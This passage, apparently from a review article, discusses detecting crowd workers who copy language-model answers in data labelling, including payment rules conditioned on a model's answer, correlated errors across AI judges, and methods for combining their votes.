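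Concern about AI use began with much higher estimates. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model to summarise text, a task that suits these models unusually well. None of the newer studies gives a separate figure for labelling.

The effect on a platform that buys six labels per task depends on where in this range AI use falls. If AI supplies 1% of labels at random, about 0.1% of tasks get two or more AI labels. At 8%, nearly 8% of tasks do. At 84%, AI supplies at least four of the six labels on 94% of tasks.

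### Paying for agreement that the model does not predict

A platform usually cannot see the answers that colluders share, but it can put its labelling questions to a language model itself. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, use the model's answers to adapt correlated agreement, the payment rule in which the platform first works out which labels go together.

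The platform gets the model's answer $z$ to each task and sorts the tasks by that answer. Within each set, it compares how often two workers give labels $k$ and $l$ to the same task with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\Delta_{klz}=P(x_a=k,\;x_b=l\mid z)-P(x_a=k\mid z)\,P(x_b=l\mid z).$$

The labels count as a match, $S(k,l,z)=1$, if $\Delta_{klz}$ is positive, and otherwise $S(k,l,z)=0$. If tasks 1 and 2 both have the model answer $z$, worker $a$ scores

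$$S(x_{a1},x_{b1},z)-S(x_{a1},x_{b2},z).$$

The platform averages these scores within each set and weights the sets by how common each model answer is.

Suppose two labels are equally common, and the model and the honest workers are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If payments are not conditioned on the model's answer, two workers who both submit it earn 0.50 per task, and two honest workers earn 0.18. Among only the comments that the model calls "abusive", the two copiers always give the same label, so their labels match as often on different comments as on the same one, and they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Honest workers tend to reject the model's answer on the same comments, the ones it got wrong. Their labels match on 68% of shared comments and 56% of different ones, so they still earn 0.12.

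This works perfectly only if the model always gives the same answer. If each run differs from the model's usual answer on a random 10% of tasks, the platform's copy no longer predicts everything the two copiers share, and they earn 0.12 as well.

Zhang and colleagues therefore prove two guarantees. The stronger one covers any strategy, including blending one's own judgement with the model's answer. It requires that, once the platform knows its own copy of the model's answer, a worker's copy reveals almost nothing more about the truth or about another worker's copy. The weaker guarantee covers workers who do some tasks honestly and, on the rest, copy the model or answer without looking. Let $X$ be a worker's own judgement, $Z_a$ and $Z_b$ the AI answers available to two workers, and $I$ the strength of the dependence between two answers. The condition is

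$$I(X_a;X_b\mid Z) > \max\{I(Z_a;Z_b\mid Z),\; I(Z_a;X_b\mid Z)\}.$$

After the platform controls for its own copy $Z$, people must still agree with each other more than AI answers agree with people or with other AI answers. Both guarantees also assume that a worker's judgement and the model's answer are related only through the true label. A photograph that misleads both the worker and the model would break this assumption.

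The researchers checked these conditions with five language models on 3,459 social media comments and 10,461 comparisons of AI answers. The stronger condition generally failed, even when all the copies came from the same model. The weaker condition generally held in that case, but answers from a different model often left much more of the dependence in place.

They then replaced some of the original workers with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen original worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

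| Task | Simple agreement | EM | Correlated agreement | Conditioned on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferred AI answer | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Conditioning adds only one or two points on the comments but 15 on the preferences. It helps most in bad cases. In the worst tenth of trials on the preference data, EM scored 0.41 or less, so it tended to rank the cheaters above the original workers. The corresponding figure for the conditioned rule was 0.77.

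These tests favoured the method, because the platform and the cheaters used the same model. A platform that does not know which model workers use can calculate the score with several candidate models and keep the lowest score, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. When few workers cheat, or each uses a different model, EM works well, because no large group of cheaters gives the same answers.

### How often different models make the same mistake

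Workers who use different models may still share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Across 71 models on one set of questions, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so part of this excess would probably appear among people too.

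Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on about 92% of comparisons in one test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes.

People's errors seem to be less correlated than those of models. Kohli estimates that ten human answers to the same items are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the panel of nine models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for human forecasters.

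Near-unanimous "errors" can also mean that the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same supposedly wrong option. Six of these questions had a wrong official answer or more than one correct option. A platform that uses gold questions could look for such cases before penalising workers.

### Combining AI judges whose errors are related

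Balasubramanian and colleagues replace the independence assumption with an Ising model, which comes from physics and describes how neighbouring particles influence each other. Let $x_i$ be 1 if judge $i$ answers "yes" and 0 otherwise. If the true label is $y$, the probability of a pattern of answers is

$$P(x\mid y)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i^{(y)}x_i+\sum_{i<k}W_{ik}^{(y)}x_ix_k\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ sets how readily judge $i$ says "yes", and $W_{ik}$ is positive if judges $i$ and $k$ tend to say it together. The log-odds that the true label is "yes" are then

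$$b_0+\sum_i a_ix_i+\sum_{i<k}b_{ik}x_ix_k,$$

where $a_i$ and $b_{ik}$ are the differences between the two true labels in $h_i$ and $W_{ik}$, and $b_0$ is a constant. A negative $b_{ik}$ makes two "yes" answers together count for less than the sum of the separate votes. If the judges depend on each other equally under both labels, the pair terms vanish and leave a weighted vote, with weights that allow for the overlap.

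Balasubramanian and colleagues report that their method beat the classical methods with six judges on relevance, toxicity and summaries. Besides the frequency of each label, the full model has 42 parameters for six judges, while Dawid-Skene has 12. For the 2,413 workers on the commercial platform described earlier, the full model would have nearly three million pair terms per label, so it suits small panels in which every judge labels every item. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) addresses the same problem with belief propagation, which passes probabilities between connected parts of a model.

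Other results suggest limited gains. Kohli found that established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would achieve, even when they used the true labels to set their weights. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested filters that keep the items with the most independent support. Across 11 settings on factual accuracy and code, no filter passed the study's checks for a real improvement over a plain majority vote.

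The average correlation is not enough to choose a method. In one experiment from the same study, a subgroup of judges increasingly failed together. The correlation between all judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent even though its majority became less reliable. Counting only support from outside the subgroup raised the share of kept items that were correct by two to five percentage points. The study recommends using a small set of trusted labels to choose the method, and its selection procedure needs about 100 of them.

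Adding more varied judges does not always help either. On one dataset, combining six leading models with five weaker ones gave 3.8 effective votes. But the majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a set of safety comparisons, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

### When the model is better than the workers

Labels can improve when truth inference adopts the answers shared by a group of AI users. In the keystroke study, participants suspected of getting outside help outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations.

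Suppose the three AI users in the ten-worker example are right 95% of the time, while the seven honest workers are still right 70% of the time. EM chooses the model's answer on every task, so its labels are 95% correct, up from 87% with the honest workers alone. A majority vote of all ten is slightly more accurate, at 95.9%, because six or seven honest workers can still overrule the model. The best possible rule counts the model's answer once, with the weight of about 3.5 honest votes, and reaches 96.3%.

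EM's confidence estimates are much less accurate than its labels. It estimates the AI users' accuracy at 100% and reports every label as certain, although one in 20 is wrong. Even with the true figure of 95%, a platform would be overconfident if it counted the model's answer three times, as with the three friends' joint answer. Kohli's panel shows the same problem on real items. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with about 99.98% expected if they were independent.

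A better model also weakens the conditioned payments. In the two-label example, if the model has accuracy $m$ and honest workers have accuracy $p$, honest workers earn

$$2m(1-m)(2p-1)^2.$$

For workers who are 80% accurate, this falls from 0.12 to 0.03 as the model's accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, and to zero if the model is always right. Zhang and colleagues warn that if AI far surpasses people, the agreement that remains between workers may reflect shared human mistakes, which the rule would reward. For tasks with a correct answer, the platform could instead buy the model's answer once and spend the savings on expert checks. That would not work for a platform that wants to know which answer people prefer, because it is paying for the workers' own opinions.
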